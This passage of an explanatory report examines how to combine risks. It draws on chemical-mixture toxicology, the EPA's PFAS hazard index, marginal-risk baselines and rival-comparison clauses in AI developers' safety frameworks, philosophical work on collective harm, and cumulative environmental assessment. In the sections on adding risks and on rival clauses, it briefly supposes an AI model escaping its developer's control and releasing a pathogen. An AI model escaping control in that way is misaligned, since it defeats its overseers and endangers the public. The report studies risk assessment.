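The crises also have to overlap in time. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under way at any given moment, all three coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time. If one cause always sets off all three, they coincide 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often. Real capacity limits are less rigid, because officials can postpone routine work or borrow staff from a neighbour, so a shortfall of 20 per cent might mean delay instead of disaster. But exhausted staff get less done, which reduces capacity when the country needs it most.

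### Chemicals in combination

Toxicologists have tested ideas about combined harm more thoroughly than anyone else, because they can measure each ingredient alone and then mix the ingredients at chosen doses, which nobody can do with crises. They mainly use two models to predict the effect of a mixture whose ingredients don't affect one another.

Concentration addition, also called dose addition, treats the chemicals in a mixture as stronger and weaker versions of the same substance. *Background Information on the Assessment of Additivity and Interactions*, from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), gives an example in which chemical A is three times as potent as chemical B. One unit of A with three units of B should then have the same effect as two units of A, or six of B. The toxicologist converts the doses to a common scale, adds them, and then looks up the effect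 of the total.

Independent action treats the ingredients of a mixture as separate hazards that work in different ways. It uses the formula for independent pathways, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is now the share of people each chemical would harm. In ATSDR's example, one chemical harms 8 per cent of people and another harms 17 per cent. If vulnerability to one is unrelated to vulnerability to the other, the mixture harms 23.6 per cent. If the people most sensitive to one are also the most sensitive to the other, it harms only 17 per cent. If they are the least sensitive to the other, it harms 25 per cent.

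The models differ most at low doses. Suppose a mixture contains eight chemicals, each at a quarter of the dose that would have a visible effect. Under independent action, the mixture has no effect because none of the chemicals has one alone, but under concentration addition it amounts to twice the dose needed for a visible effect.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, compared the models' predictions with an actual mixture of eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They tested the chemicals on yeast genetically modified to respond to estrogens. They measured each chemical alone, then mixed all eight in proportion to their potency so that no single one would account for most of the result.

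In the crucial test, each chemical was present at well below both its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest at which an experimenter detects no effect, and the concentration that produces 1 per cent of the maximum response. If every ingredient contributes less than 1 per cent, adding the effects predicts a response below 8 per cent, and independent action predicts one below 7.7 per cent. The mixture had a substantial effect, and Silva and colleagues report that both methods clearly underestimated it. Concentration addition predicted it very well.

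The quotation marks in the paper's title are apt, because a no-observed-effect concentration depends on how sensitive the experiment is. A larger experiment might have detected a slight response from one chemical alone. The combined effect is less surprising given that the eight chemicals are in effect the same substance, so their small doses add up to a large one. The finding is still a problem for a regulator who checks each chemical separately and finds nothing wrong with any of them.

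Yeast also differs greatly from an animal, which can break a chemical down or excrete it. Later experiments have largely answered this objection, at least for chemicals that act on the same hormone system. In *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005) exposed male minnows to five estrogenic chemicals and measured a yolk protein that males normally make in very small amounts. Concentration addition predicted the fish's response. EDF's *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022) describes an experiment with 15 chemicals that block male hormones, each at a dose that caused no observable harm alone. The mixture caused all six of the adverse effects studied, even at half strength. EDF is an environmental campaign group that wants regulators to assess such chemicals together, but this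 experiment fits well with the others.

On the available evidence, chemicals do not often make one another worse beyond simply adding up. In *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020) collected 1,220 mixture experiments. About a quarter of the original researchers had reported synergy and another quarter antagonism. Martin and colleagues rechecked 388 of these claims and found that most mixtures were within a factor of two of the dose that additivity predicted, a gap that ordinary variation between studies could explain. Synergy exceeded that factor in 78 cases, a fifth of the rechecked claims and about 6 per cent of all the experiments.

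Synergy is more common than average in some groups of chemicals. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, found at least twofold synergy in 7 per cent of 194 pairs of pesticides, but in 26 per cent of 136 pairs of antifoulants, the chemicals that keep barnacles off ships. ATSDR describes a 1969 study of 27 industrial chemicals in which experimenters tested every pair except one, which reacted violently when mixed. For the other 350 pairs, predictions that assumed additivity were never off by much more than a factor of five.

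This evidence has gaps. About two thirds of the studies that Martin and colleagues collected used no more than two chemicals, and few looked at outcomes such as cancer or damage to the nervous system. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* adds that most reports of synergy involve higher concentrations than people are normally exposed to, so the importance of synergy in everyday life is still disputed.

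For AI, the toxicology suggests only that contributions that look harmless alone can do serious harm together if they act on the same thing, even without any unusual interaction. It gives no reason to expect synergy as a rule, and it does not estimate how often AI harms act on the same thing.

### The hazard index

Regulators have turned concentration addition into a simple test. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by its reference dose, the level they consider safe over a lifetime, and add the results:

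Hazard index = Σ(exposure ÷ reference dose)

A hazard index above 1 means that a mixture exceeds the level of concern, even if no single chemical does. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency applied this test to four PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals, in drinking water. In one example from EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024), three of them are at 5.5, 4.1 and 4.2 parts per trillion, against a safe level of 10 for each, and the fourth is at 20, against a safe level of 2,000. Dividing each concentration by its safe level and adding the results gives an index of 0.55 + 0.41 + 0.42 + 0.01, or 1.39, although each chemical would pass a separate check.

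The water also passes under the rule itself. EPA averages the index over four quarters and rounds it to one digit. The average here is 1.34, which rounds to 1, and only an index that rounds to 2 would break the limit. The rule also treats readings as zero when they are too low for laboratories to measure reliably. In another of EPA's cases, the raw readings would give an index of 0.97, but the official figure is 0.42 because two of the four chemicals fall below the reliable level. Both provisions have good practical reasons, since a utility shouldn't be penalized for measurement noise, but the test ends up discarding the smallest contributions even though it was designed to catch small ones.

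AWWA, the water utilities' trade association that is challenging the rule in court, objects to the index on scientific grounds. In *Hazard Index for PFAS*, it says that EPA had never before set a standard for a group of contaminants with dissimilar critical health effects. A critical effect is the harm that appears at the lowest dose, and regulators base the safe level on it. If one chemical's safe level is set to protect the liver and another's to protect the thyroid, the index can exceed 1 even though neither organ is receiving too much.

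EPA (2024) replies that all four chemicals affect blood fats, development, the immune system, hormones and the blood, and that similar effects are enough reason to add doses even if the chemicals work by different mechanisms. Its independent science advisers supported this as a cautious default. The overlap in what the chemicals damage does justify adding them, but using each one's most sensitive effect will tend to overstate the danger to any single organ.

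The rule may not survive, because EPA proposed in May 2026 to repeal its limits for these four chemicals, including the index. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reported on 21 November that the repeal was not yet final. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA had earlier asked a court to strike out the limits because the agency had mishandled public comment, a procedural argument that does not dispute the toxicology.

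### Before adding risks together

The hazard index can add its quotients because they are all in the same unit, a fraction of a safe dose. AI frameworks have no equivalent. Anthropic rates risks in words such as "low" and "very low", which can't be added. OpenAI's High thresholds are verbal descriptions without a scale, so an assessor can't yet divide each of a model's abilities by its threshold and add the results. With such a scale, a model at 90 per cent of High in each of biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would score 2.7.

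Even with a scale, adding the three abilities might be wrong. ATSDR reports that when chemicals independently damage different organs, American industrial hygienists treat a mixture as over the limit only if one ingredient exceeds its own limit. The same separate assessment would suit three abilities that threaten different things. Adding them makes sense only if they strain the same thing, such as the emergency services that would respond to both a biological attack and a cyberattack.

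The figures must also cover the same period and the same kind of outcome. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to 9.6 per cent over a decade if the years are independent, so an assessor can't combine it directly with a risk of 1 per cent a decade. To add the harm from pandemics to the harm from fraud, the assessor has to convert both into a common unit such as lives or money, and people will disagree about how to do the conversion.

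Dependence is harder to determine than units. Without any information about it, an assessor knows only that the total lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. That range is 1 to 10 per cent for the ten equal pathways, but only 5 to 5.9 per cent for the list with one dominant risk, which is precise enough for most decisions. Evidence about common causes is therefore most useful when there are many risks of similar size. In probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants, engineers look for shared causes such as fires and power failures. For AI, possible shared causes include the theft of a model or a hidden flaw in one model that many products use.

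The last requirement is to count each catastrophe once. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and releases a pathogen. One team might classify this as a biological weapons risk and another as loss of control. If each team reports a risk of 1 per cent, and 0.4 percentage points of each figure come from this scenario, the combined risk is 1.6 per cent, not 2. Automated AI research creates the same problem on a larger scale, because much of its danger is that it could speed up the other threats. An assessor who gave it a separate percentage, and also raised the percentages for weapons and cyberattacks to allow for it, would count many of the same disasters twice.

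## Judging each model against the models already released

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty of combining risks by estimating only the marginal risk of its next release. If R is the risk in a given state of the world, then:

Marginal risk = R(baseline plus the new model) − R(baseline)

Absolute risk is the total level of risk that people live with after a model's release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

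The choice of baseline can change a model's estimated marginal risk more than tenfold. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack this decade is 1 per cent in a world without AI, 4 per cent with the AI tools in common use, and 6 per cent with a rival's latest model as well. A new model can do everything the others can and slightly more, so the risk once it is released is 6.5 per cent, regardless of which others are available. Its marginal risk is 5.5 percentage points compared with no AI, 2.5 compared with the common tools, and 0.5 compared with the rival's model.

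"Relative to a competitor's model" is also ambiguous. A developer may mean the risk its model adds when the competitor's is already available, or only that its model is no more dangerous than the competitor's. Two equally unreliable medical chatbots are equally dangerous in the second sense, but if the newer one attracts a million patients who used neither before, a million more people receive unreliable advice.

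*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Some policies define a danger threshold against a fixed baseline but let the developer consider other companies' models when deciding how to respond. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology against the tools of 2021, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons against the best AI models of 2023, but it may take current rivals into account when it decides whether to go ahead.

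### Why measure the difference?

A developer controls only its own releases, so it makes sense to ask what each one would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Blocking such a model would deprive its users of some benefit and protect almost nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk because society already lives with some risk from older technologies such as search engines.

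Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. To estimate marginal risk, researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then compare their work.

Marginal risk assessments can also account for overloaded institutions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), includes the possibility that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police. They also want assessors to anticipate how defences will change in response to a new risk.

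Other industries use marginal risk too. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Because the principle allows no deterioration, applying it repeatedly can't make each new system a little less safe than the last, as a rule that tolerates small deteriorations could.

### Clauses about competitors

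Thirteen AI organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most explicit clauses. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival had developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain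 more protective than the rival.

The other four companies were less direct. Google DeepMind could relax its security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon compared its models with existing tools and public research, which might include rival models.

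The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one more model achieve little if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. An attacker might well use a famous product without realising that a less familiar one is more capable.

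The argument is weaker for accidents, because a second unsafe chatbot exposes more people to bad advice. It is weaker still for loss of control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model could double the risk.

A company would also have to judge the abilities and safeguards of a rival's models from outside, although developers find it hard to assess even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for stronger protections.

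Even with perfect information, standards could fall because one careless developer might set the level for everyone, or many small reductions might add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the fall, since a company bound by it can't become the least careful, though it can come close. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because five successive changes could each fall short of a "meaningful" increase and together amount to one.

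Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody accept the practice as standard without significant analysis and public discussion. They don't call for a ban, and they leave specific remedies to later work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could enable a collective weakening of standards. Williams and colleagues cite no case in which a company used one of these clauses, so the fall in standards is a prediction.

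### Which clauses are still in force?

Anthropic's clause is gone. The policy that took effect in July 2026 contains no permission to lower required safeguards, partly because the February rewrite had already made many of them mere recommendations. Comparison with rivals now affects the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies proceeding partly by its own small contribution, it must explain:

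- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own share is small. These commitments make the company more open, but they don't limit the total risk.

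Anthropic's policy also covers the case where there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own models until it can.

OpenAI's clause appears to still be in force. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, applies the Preparedness Framework to the Astra model and links to the April 2025 update that introduced the clause. The clause may not last much longer, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

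Google DeepMind's clause comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which version 3.1 replaced in April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, mentions the company's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry broadly adopts them. The old clause rests on the same reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the new version keeps the permission. The wording from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from February 2025 and may also have changed.

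### Five releases, one point each

Suppose the chance of some catastrophe this decade is 2 per cent. Five rival developers then release models in turn, and each release raises the risk one percentage point above its level after the previous release. Every developer has a policy of adding no more than one point. All five measure the risk correctly and follow their policies, but it still rises from 2 to 7 per cent.

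Other rules would give different results:

| Limit | What the developers can do | Rise in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One point above the newest rival | All five release as planned | 5 points |
| Total risk no more than one point above the original 2% | Only the first releases | 1 point |
| Shared budget of one point, split equally | Each releases after cutting its added risk to 0.2 points | 1 point |

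The fixed baseline works here because the assessor counts every developer's releases. If each developer compared only its own model with that baseline, five models that each added one separate point would all pass, even though together they raised the total by five. A threshold tied to the technology of 2021 or 2023 has the same gap whenever the assessor looks at one model at a time.

A fixed baseline can also block a release without making anyone safer. If regulators adopt the limit after the risk has reached 7 per cent, a sixth model that adds no risk will still fail.

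A shared risk budget accounts for both the number of models and the danger of each, but someone has to divide it. Equal shares would not reflect how useful each model is. First come, first served would let the first developer use the whole budget, and an auction would favour the richest. Developers would also need a common scale of risk, which they don't have.

In the example, if better vaccines and software patches cut the risk by one point between releases, it never exceeds 3 per cent, even under the loosest rule. That rule's weakness is that it works the same way whether or not these defences arrive.

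Marginal figures can also hide risk when developers duplicate one another. A commenter in *Marginal risk is BS*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave a deliberately simple example with invented numbers. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, and any superintelligence brings a 90 per cent chance of doom. The risk is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.28 per cent with three, so the third adds only 2.88 points. Because the developers are identical, each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. Together, these contributions total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the overall risk. The calculation leaves out coordination, a limit acknowledged in the discussion. If all three agreed to stop, they would remove the entire 89.28 per cent risk.

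At the tribunal, the same method overcounts. With all four services running, the backlog grows by 30 cases a week, and removing any one service would reduce that growth by 20. The four contributions add up to 80 cases a week, though the actual growth is only 30. Marginal risks add up to the total only when the contributions neither duplicate one another nor share a limit.

### The harmless torturers

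Each of the three developers could argue that it does almost nothing wrong by continuing, because stopping would make almost no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the extreme form of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with their own victim. Each torturer turned a dial a thousand times, and although the victim couldn't feel the difference made by any single turn, they were in agony by the end of the day. The torturers then changed their method, so that each one pressed a button that turned the dials on all thousand machines by a single step. The victims suffered exactly as before, but no torturer made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

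Parfit thought that the torturers were still acting wrongly. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The outcome is worse if people suffer more.
2. Each member of a group could act in a certain way.
3. If enough of them do so, together they will make other people suffer.
4. The suffering will be greatest if all of them do so.
5. Each member knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will act in this way.
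6. Therefore each member who does so acts wrongly.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the situation, and premise 5 excuses anyone who couldn't have known about it. The controversial step is the inference from these premises to the conclusion. Someone who judges an act only by the difference it makes can accept all five premises and still deny that any one torturer does wrong, since the victims would be in agony anyway. Parfit replied that people should also consider what their act does together with the acts of others.

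Parfit also considered a simpler answer, that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If each press adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand victims, each torturer causes as much pain as before the reorganisation, but spread across all the victims. This answer also explains why it is wrong for a lone torturer to turn every dial by one step when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The argument about groups doesn't apply here, because there is no group.

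### Kagan's reply and Nefsky's objection

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that judging acts by their expected effects is enough. His best-known example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 extra chickens to be raised and killed, which is one extra chicken in expectation.

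Kagan treated the torturers in much the same way. A victim who feels fine at the start and is in agony at the end must at some point give a different answer when asked how the pain compares with the start. At least one press of the button therefore changes how the victim feels. No torturer knows which press will do so, so each risks causing real harm.

Julia Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that a victim might switch from answering "about the same" to "worse" between two steps that feel identical. "Pain" and "agony" are vague terms, like "heap". Removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap, but it doesn't follow that one particular grain made the difference.

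Nefsky also questioned the expected-harm calculation in cases with real triggers. The average effect per purchase may be one chicken, but a particular customer may have good reason to believe that the next order is a long way off, so the expected harm of their purchase could be close to zero. Whether the expected harm is large enough to make the purchase wrong depends on the case.

### Which answer fits AI?

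AI developers are unlike Parfit's torturers because there are few of them and each product has a large effect. In the example of the five releases, each developer adds a percentage point of risk. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 10,000 expected deaths per developer. We can object to this without a theory of group wrongdoing, and the fault lies in a limit that treats a percentage point as negligible. The same is true of harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice.

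Kagan's argument works well when the position of a threshold is unknown. Suppose one of the next twenty releases will overload a country's cyber-defence agency, and each is equally likely to do so. Each release then carries a twentieth of the expected harm.

Nefsky's objection matters when a company can see how much margin remains. A company that could see the tribunal's spare capacity would have expected its own service to do no harm, unless it also knew what the other three were planning. A baseline of models already released leaves out those plans, even though the difference a new release is expected to make depends on them.

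Parfit's argument is most useful where developers knowingly duplicate one another. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that the worker would have developed the cancer without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five companies liable.

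The parallel with Parfit is limited because his premises concern people who can still choose. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so a later developer has to take that release as given. Companies that run models on their own servers can still withdraw them or strengthen their safeguards. It is therefore reasonable to include irreversible releases in the baseline for a decision but add up the contributions of hosted and planned models, whose developers could still act differently.

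Anthropic defends going ahead by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. This differs from the torturers' excuse. If it is correct, the company's participation reduces the total risk, and Parfit's argument doesn't apply. But Anthropic is then claiming that its marginal risk is negative, which is a much stronger claim than that the risk is small. To support it, Anthropic would need evidence that its work reduces risk, by improving other developers' safeguards or the public's defences, more than its own models increase it.

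## How cumulative effects assessment works and what audits found

Since the 1970s, environmental agencies in the United States have had to assess cumulative effects as well as what each project adds. Canada later adopted a similar requirement. Reviewers in both countries have mostly found that officials carry out these assessments poorly.

### The 1978 definition

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a dam, before taking them. As Schultz (2012) recounts in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, the Act's main Senate sponsor, Henry Jackson, complained that governments made important decisions "in small but steady increments" that repeated the mistakes of earlier decades. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that guides agencies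 in applying the Act, addressed this concern in regulations that defined a cumulative impact as one that results from "the incremental impact of the action when added to" other past, present or "reasonably foreseeable" actions, whoever carries them out. US rules have changed since then, but this definition still contains the main parts of the idea.

The incremental impact is what the project itself adds, so it corresponds to marginal risk. But under the definition, it is only one part of the total impact. If a new dam would kill 2 per cent of a river's salmon, the agency also has to count the salmon that existing dams kill.

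Past actions belong in the sum because they have already used up some of what the river can bear. Future actions are harder to include because someone has to decide which are "reasonably foreseeable". The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for agencies, warns that analysts commonly count only projects that already have funding or are under formal review, which leaves out many viable plans at an earlier stage. Counting every proposal would overstate future effects, so the Council advises each agency to set guidelines based on its own planning process.

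The definition covers other actions regardless of who takes them, since the loss of fish is the same whether a private mine or a federal dam kills them. This matters a great deal in practice because responsibility is often widely spread. The Council cites a 1994 government review which found that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

Agencies must consider and document cumulative impacts, but Schultz points out that the Act doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. It also doesn't require them to do new research to fill gaps in the data. The Act doesn't stop an agency from going ahead after it has predicted serious cumulative harm and published the prediction.

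### Starting from the fish

An ordinary environmental assessment starts from a project and follows its effects outwards. A cumulative assessment starts from a valued component, such as a fish stock, and examines what acts on it. Duinker and Greig, in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), describe this as looking through a different lens. An assessor using it considers how a proposed power plant might affect the fish in combination with all other human activities, including upstream pollution and weekend fishing.

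Duinker and Greig warn against dismissing a project's cumulative effects just because it has no significant effect by itself. Suppose the fish in a stream are unharmed as long as people take no more than 70 per cent of the water. A project that takes 40 per cent would have no detectable effect alone, and neither would one that takes 35. Together they would take 75 per cent and devastate the fish, just as the four appeal services together overloaded the tribunal.

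An assessor who starts from the valued component can also see what to leave out. In the Council's example, a developer wants to build a power plant upstream of a trout spawning area. The assessment includes an existing mine and a planned logging operation, because both would affect the spawning area, but leaves out a nearby farming district because its sediment enters the water further downstream.

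### The handbook, step by step

The 1997 handbook is not legally binding. It divides the work into eleven steps in three stages: deciding what to study, describing the affected environment, and working out the consequences. Reviewers have found faults at every stage.

The first stage is scoping, in which the analyst chooses the effects and valued components to study. Nearly every effect on a river is cumulative in some sense, so the Council advises analysts to "count what counts". For one proposed precious-metals mine in California, officials still listed 26 existing and planned activities that might add to its effects, including landfill sites, grazing leases and an off-road vehicle race from Barstow to Las Vegas.

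Many American agencies did not mention cumulative impacts in their environmental assessments, the short studies they use to decide whether a project needs a full environmental impact statement. *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments* (McCold and Holman, 1995) examined 89 assessments and found that only 35 (39 per cent) mentioned cumulative impacts. *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) found the term in 14 of 30. These are small, old samples, and some minor projects may have had no cumulative impact worth discussing. But if an assessment doesn't mention the subject, readers can't tell whether anyone looked. The omission also matters because short assessments are common. The Council estimated that agencies prepared about 45,000 of them in a typical year, compared with 450 full statements.

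The analyst then sets boundaries in space and time. The Council's method begins with the area the project will affect. The analyst lists the valued components found there, works out how far each one extends beyond that area, and usually adopts the largest of the resulting areas. For a migratory bird, this could include its breeding grounds, flight path and wintering grounds. The period should cover the project's own effects, and be longer if lingering effects could combine with those of later projects.

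Burris and colleagues found that assessments which mentioned cumulative impacts typically described them without clear boundaries of either kind. In 18 of the assessments McCold and Holman reviewed, the agency identified only those relevant actions that were similar to its own project and usually within its own area of responsibility. A forestry agency doing this might count other timber sales but overlook a mine.

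Duinker and Greig make a similar complaint about Canada, where they say analysts look only a few years ahead, consider too few kinds of activity, and try to predict a single most likely future. Analysts aren't entirely to blame, since other developers sometimes keep their plans confidential. Duinker and Greig want the law to make developers share relevant plans, and they want analysts to compare several possible futures. Their article draws on their own careers rather than a formal review of cases, but they cite Baxter and colleagues' 2001 review of 12 Canadian assessments, which also found inadequate scoping and weak analysis.

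In the second stage, the analyst describes the condition of each valued component, the pressures on it and its capacity to withstand more. This requires a baseline, which for American agencies is normally "no action", meaning the future without the project. The Council considers this baseline often inadequate for cumulative effects, because people have already changed most environments so much. It wants the baseline to include past trends. If a river basin has lost half its wetlands, for example, losing a few more may seriously reduce its ability to absorb floods.

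Duinker and Greig give history less weight than the Council does. They argue that nobody can undo the effects of past projects, so the past matters only for what it can teach about the future. They differ from the Council partly in emphasis, since they also want forecasts to start from the present condition, which past projects have shaped. But the Council's approach is safer, because an assessor who knows only the present could mistake a fish stock at a tenth of its former size for a normal one.

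For the third stage, the Council recommends starting with a diagram of the links between human activities and the valued component. Below a hydroelectric dam, for instance, fluctuating flows can wear away the river bed and leave parts of it dry, which reduces the trout's food and spawning grounds. A complete diagram would contain more links than anyone can measure, so the analyst keeps only the important ones that evidence can support.

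The analyst must also check whether the effects add up or interact. At a dam, the combined damage may exceed the sum of the separate effects, because the turbines kill some fish and stun others, and these attract predators that eat additional fish.

Duinker and Greig say that most Canadian assessments handle this stage badly. Assessors usually study the project's own effects first, then add a token chapter on cumulative effects at the end. By then, they have already separated pressures that the fish experience together. McCold and Holman recommend discussing the cumulative impacts on each resource immediately after the direct ones.

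The analyst then judges whether the total effect is significant by comparing it with a threshold, such as a legal limit on pollution, or with official goals if no definite threshold exists. An illustrative table in the handbook shows why the total matters. In it, past actions have cut a fish population to half its 1950 level, and present and future actions will lower it by another 3 percentage points. The proposed project would raise it by 5 points, but the population would still be 48 per cent below its 1950 level.

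The same table also shows how an assessor can get the sums wrong. Its wetlands example starts with a loss of 78 per cent of the original area. The further losses it lists come to a little under a fifth of the remaining wetlands, which would bring the total loss to about 82 per cent, but the table gives 95. The further losses are percentages of the remaining wetlands, while the total is a percentage of the original area, and it is easy to confuse the two.

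McCold and Holman found that 13 of the 35 assessments that mentioned cumulative impacts dismissed them without evidence. Eight of these said there were none, and five identified possible impacts but called them insignificant. Of the remaining 22 assessments, 19 covered only some of the affected resources.

If the effects are significant, the agency should look for ways to change the project and should then monitor the results. This is difficult when much of the harm will come from other people. Before building a 16-mile highway in Pennsylvania's Lackawanna Valley, officials predicted that the factories and houses it attracted would strain local water supplies and sewers. The highway agencies couldn't control that development directly, so they helped sponsor a land-use plan for the whole valley, which its municipalities could choose to implement.

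Schultz reports that considerable confusion remained after the handbook's publication. In a later survey, practitioners named cumulative impacts as one of the subjects in which they most needed training.

### A stream in British Columbia

British Columbia's Office of the Auditor General explains the method in *Managing the Cumulative Effects of Natural Resource Development in B.C.* (2015) with an imaginary stream where salmon spawn and a nearby community gets its drinking water. A logging company builds a road, and the construction washes sediment into the stream. A year or two later, a rancher uses the road to bring in cattle, which trample the banks and foul the water. Then a new mine and some farms divert part of the flow. Regulators have limited the damage from each activity, but the remaining effects combine, and the water could become unsafe to drink and unsuitable for salmon.

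To manage such a stream, officials need to know the acceptable and current conditions of the fish habitat. In the auditors' example, the sediment limit is 200 milligrams per litre and the current level is 150. The minimum flow is 50 cubic metres per minute and the current flow is 70.

Suppose the mine and the farms would each take 10 cubic metres per minute, from a point upstream of the road and the cattle. The same amount of sediment then enters less water:

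| Projects approved | Flow (minimum 50) | Sediment (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 150 |
| Mine only | 60 | 175 |
| Farms only | 60 | 175 |
| Both | 50 | 210 |

Each project would pass both tests on its own. If both go ahead, there is just enough water, but the sediment exceeds its limit even though neither project adds any sediment. This simplified calculation ignores the fact that a slower stream would drop some of its sediment. A real assessor would need measurements.

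In the auditors' account, a forecast above 200 triggers a discussion about whether and how the project should proceed, rather than automatically blocking it. Duinker and Greig point out that officials can reduce cumulative effects by changing existing developments, the proposed project or future ones. In this case, changing the existing developments may be cheapest. If the logging company stabilised its road and the rancher fenced off the banks, together cutting the sediment entering the stream by about 5 per cent, the level would fall to 200 and both new projects could go ahead. A review of the mine alone would probably miss this solution, since the mine would appear to need no change.

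### What the auditors found

The auditors then examined whether the province had what it needed to make such decisions. They focused on the Skeena region in the northwest, where developers had proposed many mines and gas projects.

They found no law or directive that explicitly required any ministry to manage cumulative effects when authorising the use of natural resources. The province's four natural resource ministries administered 92 statutes. Only one explicitly allowed officials to assess cumulative effects, and most projects were too small to come under it. In the forests ministry, which issued most of the permits, some staff believed they could consider cumulative effects, while others believed they had no authority to.

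Information was also lacking. The auditors studied three of the region's 16 land-use plans in detail and found 18 values, their term for valued components, including water, wildlife and timber. Some of these values may have been out of date, because two of the plans were older than industries such as liquefied natural gas. The plans defined an acceptable condition for only five of the 18 values, and more than half of those conditions applied only to forestry, so they couldn't limit the combined effects of logging and other industries such as mining.

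The current condition of most values was unknown. For one plan area, the ministry had reported on three values in 2004 but had not monitored them since. The auditors found no similar reporting for the region's other 15 plans. In the stream example, this would mean that officials usually lacked both the 200 and the 150.

The ministry told the auditors that it considered cumulative effects when it issued permits. The auditors found little evidence of this in the files, which often didn't record officials' reasons. These gaps make the ministry's claim impossible to check, but they don't prove that officials ignored cumulative effects.

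The ministry had been developing a Cumulative Effects Framework since 2011, whose ten priority values included water quality, moose and grizzly bears. The auditors thought it had potential, but their main concern was that nobody had decided how its assessments would influence permits, so officials could produce a good assessment and still have no obligation to use it.

The ministry replied that it had avoided the word "thresholds" because thresholds "would be subjective and indicate a false precision" in such an ecologically diverse province. It preferred to respond to increasing risk in graduated steps.

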